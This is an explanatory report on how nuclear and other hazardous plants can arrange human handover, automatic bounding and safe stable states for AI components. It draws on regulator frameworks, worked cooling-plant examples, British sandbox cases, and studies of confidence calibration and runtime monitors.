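# Human handover and safe stable states for AI in regulated, hazardous industries

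## What does AI do in a regulated plant, and what can happen when it fails?

Nuclear power stations, chemical works and similar installations are so hazardous that the state controls who may run them and how. Their operators have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns from data to do work that would otherwise take human intelligence. Most of it so far searches documents or inspects images. Some engineers want it to move valves, and a few want it to help run reactors. Any such system will eventually fail or meet conditions its designers did not foresee, so they must plan beforehand for either a person to take control in time or the equipment to bring the plant to a safe state and keep it there.

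### The vocabulary of plant safety

A regulated activity is work, such as running a reactor, that the law allows only under a licence or permit and under a safety regulator's supervision. The dutyholder (called the licensee in some countries) is the organisation legally responsible for the safety of that work. It keeps that responsibility even if it buys its AI from a supplier.

Safety functions are the things a plant must keep doing to control its hazard. In a reactor, this means controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel and confining the radioactive material. Designers protect these functions through defence in depth, which uses several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes harm. One common layer is the trip, an automatic shutdown or isolation triggered when a measured value, such as a temperature, crosses a set limit.

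The dutyholder sets out why the plant is safe enough in a safety case, a documented argument with evidence. In Britain, the dutyholder must use it to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Roughly, this means adding precautions until the cost and trouble of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the safety it would add.

Under ALARP, a dutyholder must show that an AI is a better choice than conventional equipment, even if engineers have limited its outputs so tightly that every possible output is safe. A random number generator within the same limits would be just as safe, so safe outputs alone don't justify using the AI. The safety consultancy Adelard makes this point in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

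### Where AI could sit in the plant

An AI-supported function is a task in the plant that an AI component performs, advises on or partly controls. How much its failure matters depends first on where it is used. Andreas Bye, of the Halden research project in Norway, classifies these uses in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026). He starts with the simplest part of the control loop and works outward. He defines the control loop as all the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, including those performed by human operators.

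Plant control centres on simple automatic loops, such as one that holds the level of liquid in a tank. A sensor measures the level, a controller compares it with the target, and a valve opens or closes. The controller is usually a PID controller, which bases its correction on the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. AI can replace the PID controller. Bye cites a case from the chemical industry in which a classic PID controller could not control a tank adequately, but a trained machine-learning controller worked perfectly.

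Bye would require AI in a nuclear plant to be confined, with a limited set of inputs and a limited output, so that engineers can test it for exactly the job it will do. He then applies the three questions the US nuclear regulator uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? In his view, confinement and testing address the first two questions, and backup safety systems address the third.

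According to Adelard's analysis, the output of an AI component often varies erratically with its inputs, so good results at two test points do not guarantee a good result between them. The component can also overreact to sensor noise, so that its output swings when the true signal is steady. Confinement therefore gives better assurance about how much damage a failure can do than about how often failures will occur.

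The safety loop surrounds the simple loop and is separate equipment that shuts the plant down in an emergency. Engineers secure it with diversity (different technologies for the same job), analogue backups and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that the logic does what its specification requires. The nuclear industry has been wary of putting even ordinary digital equipment in this loop, and Bye judges that the field does not seem ready for AI. He allows that an AI might work alongside traditional protection if the safety case relies only on the traditional part.

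Control room operators close the full loop from noticing a problem to acting on it, and AI could help them at every stage. It might filter alarms, which tend to arrive in floods during a disturbance, suggest a diagnosis, or carry out parts of a procedure. Bye's diagram also includes a path on which AI runs the plant and bypasses the control room, though operators can interrupt it. He can imagine this being acceptable where the worst accident would hurt few people, such as with a nuclear battery in a satellite, a plant deep underground in a remote place, or a reactor on the Moon. He expects ordinary industrial plants will probably still need some kind of human oversight.

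Some AI is used offline, outside the control loop, for maintenance planning, design and the study of past events. Its users are mostly engineers, who have time to check an answer before anyone acts on it. The Halden project was already using an early form of machine learning to check instruments in the 1990s. Offline AI can still cause harm. The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) give an example in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). An AI with no control over the reactor studies maintenance records from a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine begins to trip for no good reason, each turbine trip leads to a reactor trip, and the reactor's safety systems have to work more often than they should.

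An offline tool can also end up in live use. A program that searches old event reports for an engineer raises few regulatory concerns, but once it gives the control room live advice, Bye would treat it like any other advisory system inside the loop.

### Automation and autonomy

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation carries out a specific task by rules written in advance. A trip is automation, and an engineer can state beforehand exactly when it will act. Autonomy is the capacity to respond to situations that nobody pre-programmed or anticipated, for instance by working around failed equipment without outside help. AI can provide autonomy, but many AI tools only advise people, and a system may be autonomous without AI.

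The distinction matters to anyone who might have to take over from the AI. The regulators note that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and readily see when a circuit is misbehaving. Most modern AI has no such logic for them to learn. An autonomous system may also reach a correct goal in an unusual way. Adelard warns that its first actions can look just like a failure and prompt an unnecessary intervention.

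Adelard grades an AI's authority in four levels. At the lowest, the AI supplies information. At the second, it gives advice, which an operator must actively accept before it takes effect. At the third, limited control, it can act by itself within a narrow scope, such as setting the flow through one pipe, but an operator may veto its actions. At the fourth, full autonomy, it plans sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight. Without big advances in assurance, Adelard expects full autonomy only where safety is not at stake or where outside constraints limit everything the system could do, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

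### What plants use at the end of 2026

Nuclear plants have adopted AI quickly, almost entirely at the information level. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported in October that suppliers had offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and that most had accepted. The best-known product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon built with three industry bodies. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that NIVA became available to the whole fleet in August after a six-month pilot. One part of it uses regulatory and technical documents to answer plain-language questions, and another finds records of similar events at other plants. IEEE Spectrum's article stressed that NIVA and its rival from Nuclearn report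 to humans and stay well away from plant operation.

That boundary may shift a little. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes a planned troubleshooting assistant that would produce plans for degraded components or system conditions. Advice about equipment that is already degraded is much closer to the control loop than document search is. Austin's March slides scheduled the module for the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year.

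Elsewhere the work is experimental. Britain's regulator tried out its methods on two AI applications. ONR (2026) describes both as computer vision, software that examines images or video, with likely uses in monitoring and inspection. At Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, engineers tested a diagnostic program, PRO-AID, on a rig for components of sodium-cooled reactors. It identified a faulty sensor, and a language model generated an explanation of the fault for the operators (Enlit, *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*).

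Control is still at the stage of trials and plans. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a US first. Automatic control of this kind need not be autonomous in the regulators' sense. A $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy goes further by including work on automating reactor control with AI, according to *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026).

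The most ambitious proposal comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which in July 2026 presented a plan to build AI into ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, from design through to operation and maintenance. One of the five layers in the plan's AI architecture controls the physical system. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, objects that large language models are opaque, while nuclear safety demands transparency. The objection is sound for language models, which can invent plausible falsehoods, but weaker for a small, fixed machine-learning controller, because engineers can to some extent check that it gives the same output for the same input.

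In 2024, the three regulators said that experience with AI in nuclear safety and security applications was limited. That is still largely true, despite two years of rapid adoption. Plants now have a good deal of experience with AI that reads documents, but very little with AI whose failure an operator would have to catch within minutes.

### How an AI-supported function fails

Engineers judge a conventional controller against a specification that states what it should do for every input. Any departure is a fault, which they can in principle find and repair. An AI component usually has no complete specification. Adelard points out that if someone could write down the right response to every input, ordinary software could probably do the job. The training data take the place of the specification, so nobody can list all the possible failures in advance. Repair is also difficult, because retraining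 changes the component's behaviour across all inputs and is likely to introduce new errors while removing old ones.

Adelard concludes that an AI component currently cannot match the reliability of conventional software. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in 2024 that there was no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, so the safety case lacks a number it would normally include. Bye contrasts the 94% correct answers that AI developers may cite with the failure rates of around one in a million used in nuclear process control.

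AI systems fail in different ways depending on how much authority they have. An assistant may give a wrong answer confidently, or omit a crucial fact, which is harder to notice. A controller may set a value too high or too low, or make it oscillate. Any of these systems may also get worse gradually as sensors age or the plant changes, until the incoming data no longer resemble the training data. Gradual decline is difficult for staff because their trust is based on months in which the system worked well.

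Whether a failure does harm depends on what surrounds the AI, and Adelard describes three ways to argue that the arrangement is acceptable. The dutyholder can show that the plant tolerates the failure, for example because a physical stop keeps a valve within a safe range. It can show that another safeguard, automatic or human, will prevent the hazard. Or it can accept some remaining risk because the AI removes a larger one. The regulators give the example of work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling hazardous material, where the radiation dose that workers avoid may far outweigh a negligible risk that the AI damages the containment.

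Handover is part of the argument from prevention. Adelard reasons that when a monitor detects trouble, a conventional system will seldom be able to do the AI's job, so control will probably pass to a person. This reasoning is convincing for tasks such as interpreting video, but weaker for tasks such as cooling, where designers could keep a simple controller on standby that might do the work less efficiently but well enough.

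### Two invented plants

The effect of a change in circumstances is also easiest to see in cooling. In each of two hypothetical plants, neither of them a reactor, an AI adjusts the flow of cooling water to a heated liquid whose temperature limit is 10 °C above normal. This is limited control in Adelard's sense. The slow plant is a tank holding 100 tonnes of a water-like liquid, heated at 200 kilowatts. The fast plant is a pipework loop holding 2 tonnes of the same liquid, heated at 1 megawatt.

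If the AI in each plant misreads a sensor and shuts off the cooling while the heating continues, the slow plant reaches its limit after nearly six hours and the fast plant after about 84 seconds. In the slow plant, an operator could spot the rising temperature on a routine round, check a second thermometer, telephone an engineer and open the valve by hand. The fast plant may reach its limit while the operator is still working out which alarm to believe.

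The software and the error are the same in both plants, but an arrangement that suits one could be useless in the other. For each plant, the designers have to work out who takes over from the AI, how soon that person must act, and when the plant must go to a safe stable state without waiting for anyone. In a safe stable state, the hazard is contained and the essential safety functions can continue for a long time without hurried action.

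## Which circumstances decide whether control should pass to a person?

Speed alone probably rules out a human takeover in the fast cooling plant. Designers also need to know how much harm a failure could do, how much the AI may do without permission, what state the plant is in and who is on duty.

### The regulators' four regions

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI on a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously a failure could affect safety or security. The horizontal axis shows the AI's autonomy, from systems that inform people's decisions to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The regulators divide each axis in half, which gives four regions.

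| | AI informs or assists the people who decide | AI operates, under supervision or almost alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region three, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

Regions three and four differ in whether a person can check the AI's output before it takes effect. Engineers who use AI to plan the maintenance of a safety system can spend a week checking its answer. They could still miss an error, which might then remain in the plant, so the regulators call for a robust verification process in region three. In region four, a person may be able to check the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. Either the AI has to work properly, or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage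 when it fails. A dutyholder who has no failure rate to cite will find it very hard to rely on the AI alone.

The regulators do not say how long a reasonable time is, and the chart uses autonomy as a rough stand-in for it. Autonomy does not always match the time available. In the slow cooling plant, the AI closes the valve without asking anyone, which puts it on the right of the chart, but an operator has nearly six hours to reopen the valve. If the AI in the fast plant only recommended a valve setting, it would belong on the left, yet an operator with 84 seconds could do little more than accept or ignore the recommendation. Designers therefore have two deadlines to consider: when the AI's output takes effect and when that effect later does harm. A takeover can work if a person can reliably meet either one.

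A dutyholder also has to look for indirect effects before it can place an AI correctly on the vertical axis. The regulators discuss their turbine-maintenance example under the heading of failures with minimal or no impact on safety, even though that AI's advice led to reactor trips.

### Levels of authority and kinds of oversight

Adelard's four levels of authority (information, advice, limited control and full autonomy) divide the horizontal axis more finely. At each level, the operator has a different job when the AI goes wrong.

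An operator who receives only information from the AI can normally check it against other sources. But Adelard questions whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to spot an error, since a plant may buy the AI to get through more work or to employ less-skilled staff. Advice is harder to check because its reasons are obscure. Operators may come to accept all of it or, after enough false alarms, ignore all of it.

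When an AI has limited control, engineers can list the ways its output might be wrong, such as a flow that is too high or too low, and prepare a response to each. They cannot do this for an AI with full autonomy, because nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take. A monitor (a device or program that watches the AI and triggers a response when it leaves set bounds) can then react only once the plant is in an unsafe state, when a person may have very little time left to take over.

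One system may work at several levels. A program that displays temperatures, recommends a flow and then sets it does three jobs, and the designers may need a different fallback for each.

Adelard lists three main factors that determine how much human oversight an AI system needs and can have: how critical the function is, how much autonomy the AI has, and how good the interface is between the AI and the operator. The interface includes procedures and logs as well as screens, because operators may need all of them to work out what the AI has been doing.

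More critical functions need more human oversight, but people can provide less of it as the AI becomes more autonomous. When an AI makes decisions in real time, people may only be able to oversee it by reading logs, studying trends and auditing the results, none of which will stop a failure in progress. The dutyholder may then have to reduce the AI's autonomy until operators have adequate control. Adelard thinks AI will most likely not be an option for some highly critical functions.

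There are also three common names for the operator's role:

- **Human-in-command:** the AI acts only when someone asks it to, and does only the task specified.
- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person has to mediate all of the AI's decisions, or at least the key ones.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the AI carries on by itself while a person supervises and steps in when necessary.

Adelard considers human-in-the-loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses. It suggests human-in-command for more critical applications, or for a trial period before the AI gets more autonomy. It also accepts that a person in the loop may not suit rapid decisions or large volumes of data, which are two of the main reasons for wanting AI. Operators who want speed will tend to choose human-on-the-loop. That arrangement depends most on handover, because the supervisor must notice a problem and then take over a task the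 AI has been doing.

Adelard attributes these three modes to the "EU AI Safety Act" and cites Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which deals with human oversight. The terms appeared earlier, in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, which recommend all three as ways of achieving proper oversight. According to IRIS Merlin's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, an independent expert group set up by the European Commission wrote the guidelines, so the modes seem to have begun as expert advice. They are useful labels, but a dutyholder who picks one still has to show that the person can do the job.

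### What the safety case can claim

Whichever mode the dutyholder chooses, the safety case must support at least one of Adelard's three claims: tolerance of the AI's failure, prevention of the harm, or removal of a greater risk. The dutyholder can make a different claim for each hazard, so one AI system may need all three.

Tolerance means that the plant carries on normally whatever the AI outputs, so nobody has to judge whether the output is correct. It is the hardest claim to prove, because engineers must know the full range of possible outputs and show that every combination of them is safe. This is practicable for a couple of valve settings within fixed limits, but not for a system that plans its own sequences of actions. Adelard adds that tolerance may hold only for certain types of failure or modes of operation.

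The claim of prevention covers both automatic equipment and people. Something outside the AI must detect the problem and act early enough, so a safety case that relies on an operator as the safeguard has to show that the operator can do both.

Handover is not always the cautious choice, because recovering from an AI's failure can put a person in danger. A dutyholder who argues that the AI removes a greater risk should count that danger too. For example, a robot might spare workers a dose of radiation but break down inside a shielded cell, and someone would have to go in and fetch it. If the rescue is much more dangerous than the original task, Adelard thinks the AI would need to be so dependable that the dutyholder probably could not justify using it.

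### Circumstances that change by the hour

Designers decide how much authority an AI has, but plant conditions keep changing. If maintenance staff have drained the slow plant's tank to 20 tonnes and left the heater on, the liquid takes about 70 minutes to reach its limit without cooling, instead of nearly six hours. If the liquid is also 5 °C warmer than normal when the AI fails, it takes about 35 minutes. An operator who walks past every two hours would normally have at least two chances to notice the fault in time, but would probably miss it if the tank were drained and warm.

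Other faults can leave the operator without a way to judge whether to take over. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can usually recognise a bad reading by comparing it with other instruments. If the second thermometer is away for repair, the operator in the slow plant cannot make that comparison. The regulators also warn of common-cause failure, in which one flaw affects every place that uses the same AI. One operator might cope with losing AI control of one cooling loop, but could hardly cope with losing it on four at once.

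How long staff have been on duty matters, as well as how many there are. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio, of the US-based Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), told EPRI Journal (2025) that inspectors who work through miles of inspection data around the clock get tired, and that it matters whether they are at the start or the end of a shift. A safety case that assumes an alert person may therefore not hold late in a shift.

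An AI's mistake can become irreversible partway through a job. A worker can easily move an item of waste out of the wrong tray, but not out of a drum that has since been filled with cement and sealed. A person can correct the mistake without hurry until the drum is sealed, but a takeover after that may come too late to help, so the check has to come before the irreversible step.

The dutyholder can account for these changes in the operational envelope, the range of conditions within which the AI is permitted to act. For the slow plant, the envelope might require at least 80 tonnes in the tank, two working thermometers and an operator on site. When one of those conditions fails, the AI gives up control at once. The operator then takes over while the plant is still healthy and there is time to act, which is much easier than taking over after the AI has failed.

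### An order for the decision

These points suggest considering the options in order, starting with the one that requires the least of people when the AI fails. The dutyholder should first ask whether the job needs AI, since the three regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do it.

1. **Tolerate the failure.** If every possible output is safe, nobody needs to detect the failure or respond to it quickly.
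2. **Bound the AI automatically.** Conventional equipment can restrict the output to a safe range or check it independently. This works without anyone diagnosing what has gone wrong inside the AI. The price is some lost benefit, because a tightly restricted AI has less room to improve on ordinary control.
3. **Hand over to a person.** This is suitable if someone can notice the problem, has the means to act and can finish in time, even in the worst conditions that the envelope allows.
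4. **Go to a safe state.** If no one can be relied on to act in time, equipment should put the plant in a safe condition without waiting for anyone.

The safe state comes last partly because it stops useful work, and partly because needless shutdowns put demands on the safety systems, which the regulators want to avoid. It still has to be available whenever the plan relies on a handover, because the person may not respond. If there is no safe state and no one could take over in time, the AI should not perform the function unless one of the first two options is enough.

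In the slow plant, a physical stop that keeps the valve partly open might let through enough water to hold the temperature below its limit. The dutyholder could then tolerate the AI's error. If the stop lets through too little water, an operator can take over, provided the tank is reasonably full. In the fast plant, the same shortfall requires a trip that switches off the heater.

Bounding works only when some outputs are dangerous whatever the circumstances. A device can block a cooling flow rate that falls in a dangerous range. But an AI that sorts pictures into "sound" and "defective" has two outputs, both permissible, and the harm comes from giving the wrong one. For that kind of AI, the second option has to be an independent check on the object itself.

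### Welds, sludge and mixed waste

This order can be tried on realistic cases from four British dutyholders that took part in a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators work out together how to assure a new technology before anyone applies for permission to use it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the cases, each of which involves machine learning that performs a single task and does not keep learning in service. The participants found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework, but this is not a formal regulatory position, and much depends on the detailed design.

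Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station are interested in AI that reads radiographs, X-ray-like images that show flaws inside welds. A missed flaw could lead to a leak of radioactive material. One AI component would sort the images into cleared and defective, and another would decide which defects need action. A qualified radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of the rest. The target is to detect actionable defects with 90% probability at a 95% confidence level, which ONR gives as the current industry standard.

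The plant cannot simply tolerate a missed flaw, although the other layers of protection reduce the danger, and no numerical limit on the AI's output would help. The remaining safeguard is the radiographer, who has plenty of time. But most of the AI's dangerous mistakes would be among the films it had cleared, which the radiographer seldom checks. If the AI only just met its target, it would miss 10 of every 100 actionable defects, and a random sample of one in ten cleared films would contain only about one of those 10.

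The sample is more useful as a warning that the AI has deteriorated. If the sample shows more misses than expected, the dutyholder can stop accepting welds and have radiographers reread the stored films. This handover takes days, and it works as long as people can still reach and repair the welds. ONR mentions that robots might eventually machine and weld during the inspection. The AI's verdict could then take effect almost immediately, and the function would move from region three towards region four.

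False alarms could also undermine the arrangement. According to ONR, the developers train and test the models on images of each type of defect but not on images of sound welds. These tests cannot measure how often the AI will flag a sound weld. Frequent false alarms would give the radiographer a lot of needless work and make a real defect easier to overlook.

Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old British nuclear sites, supplied the two waste cases. In one, an AI system analyses video of falling drops of waste sludge, measuring how they deform to estimate how runny the sludge is. It then recommends how far to fill a storage skip, but an operator makes the final decision. The provisional target is for the system to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three.

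That target is reasonable, though it looks low, if the operator uses the middle of the three readings, because the middle one is always right when two are right and one is badly wrong. The method fails if the same fault, such as a dirty lens, spoils all three, and the operator may be unable to tell by eye. A fixed maximum fill level would prevent overfilling whatever the AI advised, but would leave some of the skip unused. Any remaining doubt is easy to handle because the sludge can wait. The operator can stop, leave the skip part-filled and measure the sludge another way, so the handover and the safe state are almost the same.

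The other waste case is harder. To help separate intermediate-level waste from the less radioactive low-level waste, AI would identify particular items by sight, which people do now. A conventional gamma radiation detector would then check those items. ONR reports that the manual process sends nothing to the wrong category, and the dutyholders want to keep that record while working faster. The AI's detection performance is currently about 80%.

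The gamma detector is the kind of independent check the second option requires, but in ONR's description it checks only what the AI has already found. If the 80% is the share of target items the AI finds, the AI misses one in five, and those might never reach the detector. Passing all the waste through the detector would remedy this. Otherwise, a person has to search whatever the AI leaves behind, which would use up much of the time saved.

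A person could take over the sorting only at human speed, so if the AI fails, the line must first stop or slow down. Waste sitting still on a sorting table is fairly safe. The order of the last two options is therefore reversed here, so equipment stops the line and then people take over without hurry. This is a sensible pattern wherever stopping is cheap and safe.

ONR also suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as operators learn how often the AI errs. This is sound if the early trials include enough of the rare, difficult items. A year of sorting only easy waste would give little reason to remove the human check.

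### Anomaly detection at RegLab

The International RegLab project, a sandbox coordinated by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), involves organisations from seven countries. In October 2025, about 30 regulators, operators, suppliers and technologists met in Toronto to examine a hypothetical AI that monitors live data from many plant sensors for unusual behaviour. According to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, the AI's purposes were to detect faults early, manage the plant's changing level of risk, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

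All these uses involve information or advice, so the AI would stay on the left of the regulators' chart, but they need different fallbacks. If the AI only adds an early warning to the existing alarms and trips, the plant can tolerate a missed anomaly because it is no worse off than before, provided operators keep up their own checks. A maintenance schedule gives engineers time to review the AI's reasoning, although an error they miss may weaken equipment months later. If the control room uses the AI's estimate of risk to decide whether to take a pump out of service, someone should confirm the estimate by conventional means before the pump stops.

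Advice to run closer to the limits is different, because following it leaves people less time to correct it. If the fast cooling plant ran 5 °C closer to its temperature limit, the 84 seconds would fall to 42. A human takeover would then be much less likely to succeed, even though the AI had not operated any valves itself.

The participants were especially cautious about this use. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. They suggested corroborating the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only to supplement conventional analysis. They also wanted tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. These proposals mostly fall under the second option, automatic bounding, and give it priority over relying on an operator's judgement.

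According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants also concluded that AI which explains its output is not enough where the safety stakes are high. Their caution was justified, because an operator with 42 seconds may not have time to finish reading an explanation that would help an engineer with a day to study it.

If the AI that justified the smaller margin stops working, that margin is no longer justified. The plant is still within its limits at that point, so the operators can restore the old margin without a shutdown. They need a rule requiring them to start as soon as the AI is in doubt, because if they wait for a second sign of trouble, they may have less time to deal with it than the old margin would have allowed.

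## How is it detected that the AI can no longer be relied on?

A rule requiring operators to act as soon as the AI is in doubt works only if something raises that doubt in time. The doubt may come from a monitor, an ordinary plant alarm or a person who thinks a reading looks odd. All of these miss some failures, and monitors also raise false alarms.

### What the monitors read

Adelard sorts monitors into three kinds, according to whether they read the AI's surroundings, its internal state or its outputs.

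An environment monitor checks the AI's inputs and operating conditions, and triggers when they leave the range the AI was designed for. In the slow cooling plant, a few lines of conventional code could check that the tank holds at least 80 tonnes and that the two thermometers roughly agree. Images are harder to check. An AI may work only in good light, and a program cannot measure the light in a photograph as easily as it can read a level gauge. Adelard suggests changing the surroundings instead, by installing lamps and measuring the light level, or restricting the AI to a narrower range that is easier to check. In the extreme case, the monitor would accept only inputs that engineers had already tested, which would remove much of the AI's ability to handle new ones.

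An environment monitor can also miss an unfamiliar combination of measurements when each one is within range. For example, the training data might include days when the tank was nearly full and days when the cooling water was unusually warm, but no day with both.

A health monitor reads signals inside the AI, such as a confidence value or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. It triggers when these signals suggest that the output is uncertain or that the input is beyond what the AI can handle. The monitor is usually part of the AI or depends on it, so a single flaw can make both unreliable.

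*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) gives illustrative figures for a driverless factory vehicle that show how serious this dependence can be. The vehicle's navigation gets worse over time and would cause a collision about once in ten years without intervention. An anomaly detector inside the vehicle, an operator with a remote override and a hard-wired stop button each fail one time in ten. A separate laser-based system fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target.

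But Chambers warns that the detector may fail together with the AI if both learned from similar data. The detector then adds no protection, and the estimate only just meets the target of one collision in 100,000 years. The override and the stop button both need an operator to act, so if the operators are waiting for the detector's alarm, only the laser system is left, and the estimate becomes one collision in 1,000 years.

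A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs and triggers when one breaks a limit that engineers know to be safe, such as a minimum flow of cooling water. It cannot detect a wrong output that lies within the limits. Some jobs allow a fuller check. For example, if the AI proposes a sequence of valve movements, engineers can first test it on a digital twin, a computer model of the plant. Adelard points out that an AI used this way may fail often and still be useful, provided the check can identify a good answer.

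CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise monitoring the physical plant as well as the AI. A temperature alarm on the tank responds to any failure that overheats the liquid, but only after the liquid has begun to warm. Detection from plant data can also miss faults. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports tests of a learned fault detector on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. The detector's average score over 20 faults was 0.77. The score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen faulty sample as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Specialists widely regard three of the 20 faults as undetectable, and most published work leaves them out. Dutyholders should therefore check which faults a high detection rate covers.

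### Why a confidence value is not a probability

Many AI models report a confidence value with each answer, but the usual formula for this value does not include how often the model is right. If the AI hands over to a human whenever the value drops below, say, 90%, that threshold doesn't necessarily correspond to a 90% chance of being right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes the formula, called softmax. The network first computes a raw score for each possible answer. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do.

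Suppose a weld-inspection network gives "sound" a raw score of 4 and "defective" a raw score of 1. Softmax turns these into 95% and 5%. If training had produced scores twice as large, 8 and 2, the network would give the same verdict with 99.8% confidence.

An AI's confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. Engineers can rescale the scores to match a set of test results, but the scores may become inaccurate when conditions change. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how this affected 16 networks that interpret satellite and aerial images. On two sets of clear images, confidence and accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points on average. Under severe simulated cloud, the gap grew to 25 points for general-purpose networks and 44 points for those trained on satellite or aerial imagery.

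Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule for setting aside low-confidence images would have accepted nearly all the images. Neither rescaling the confidence scores nor combining several networks fixed the problem. Another method roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear images. A dirty window in front of a camera in a waste-handling cell could plausibly cause the same problem.

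Having a person review the AI's low-confidence answers fails when the questions are hard enough, because those answers are then about as likely to be wrong as the high-confidence ones. According to *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), language models' confidence on very difficult biomedical questions separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as guessing would.

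Adelard advises against treating any such confidence value as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. It is still worth raising an alarm when confidence falls suddenly, though a high value is a poor reason to leave the AI in charge.

### Why unfamiliar inputs get through

An AI is most likely to go wrong on inputs unlike its training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses road signs to show how gaps arise in what an AI can handle. A car built for Europe may meet a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions its designers intended. It may also meet a European sign so rare that the training data contain only a few pictures of it, or a sign that the data do cover but the network failed to learn. A detector that compares signs with the training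 data has no basis for flagging the last kind.

Many detectors rely on the network's own features or confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cannot work reliably. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane happens to share some of those features. The network's confidence can measure uncertainty about which label to choose, which is different from uncertainty about whether any label applies.

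The experiments support this argument. With the alarm threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, an average of over 60% of unfamiliar images also passed across 14 models. In a language test, over 92% of the unfamiliar examples passed. Larger models did better, but performance on the hard cases improved very slowly with size. Training a network with an extra "anything else" category helped only when the examples in that category resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later, which a plant's designers cannot count on.

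Learned controllers have a similar problem. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a comparison in which several standard detectors scored close to 0.5, although a few did clearly better.

A model's predictions can be uncertain even inside its training range, because the data there may be sparse or noisy (*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, 2025).

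Hodge and colleagues add that an AI may handle an unfamiliar input well. Even a detector that finds every unfamiliar input would therefore raise needless alarms. Adelard concludes that dutyholders should not rely heavily on these detectors for now. It recommends making the AI more robust and working out in the hazard analysis what would happen if an unfamiliar input went undetected. This is the right order of priorities for a hazardous plant, because the hazard analysis does not depend on detection research succeeding.

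### Three monitors on a runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests several monitors working together on an aviation task. The researchers trained a small network to find the runway in pictures taken during landing. By their strict standard, it was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in its training data.

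They added two environment monitors and a health monitor. One environment monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the planned approach. The other checked four properties of the picture, including its brightness. The health monitor compared values inside the network with those from correct detections during training. The results, scaled to 1,000 images, were:

| Monitor | Wrong results caught (of 202) | Correct results rejected (of 798) |
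|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 46 | 159 |
| Picture properties | 41 | 150 |
| Network's internal values | 40 | 66 |
| All three together | 97 | 311 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they did little better than random rejection. They rejected 408 images in 1,000, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors. Of the 592 images that passed, 105 (18%) were still wrong, compared with 20% without monitors.

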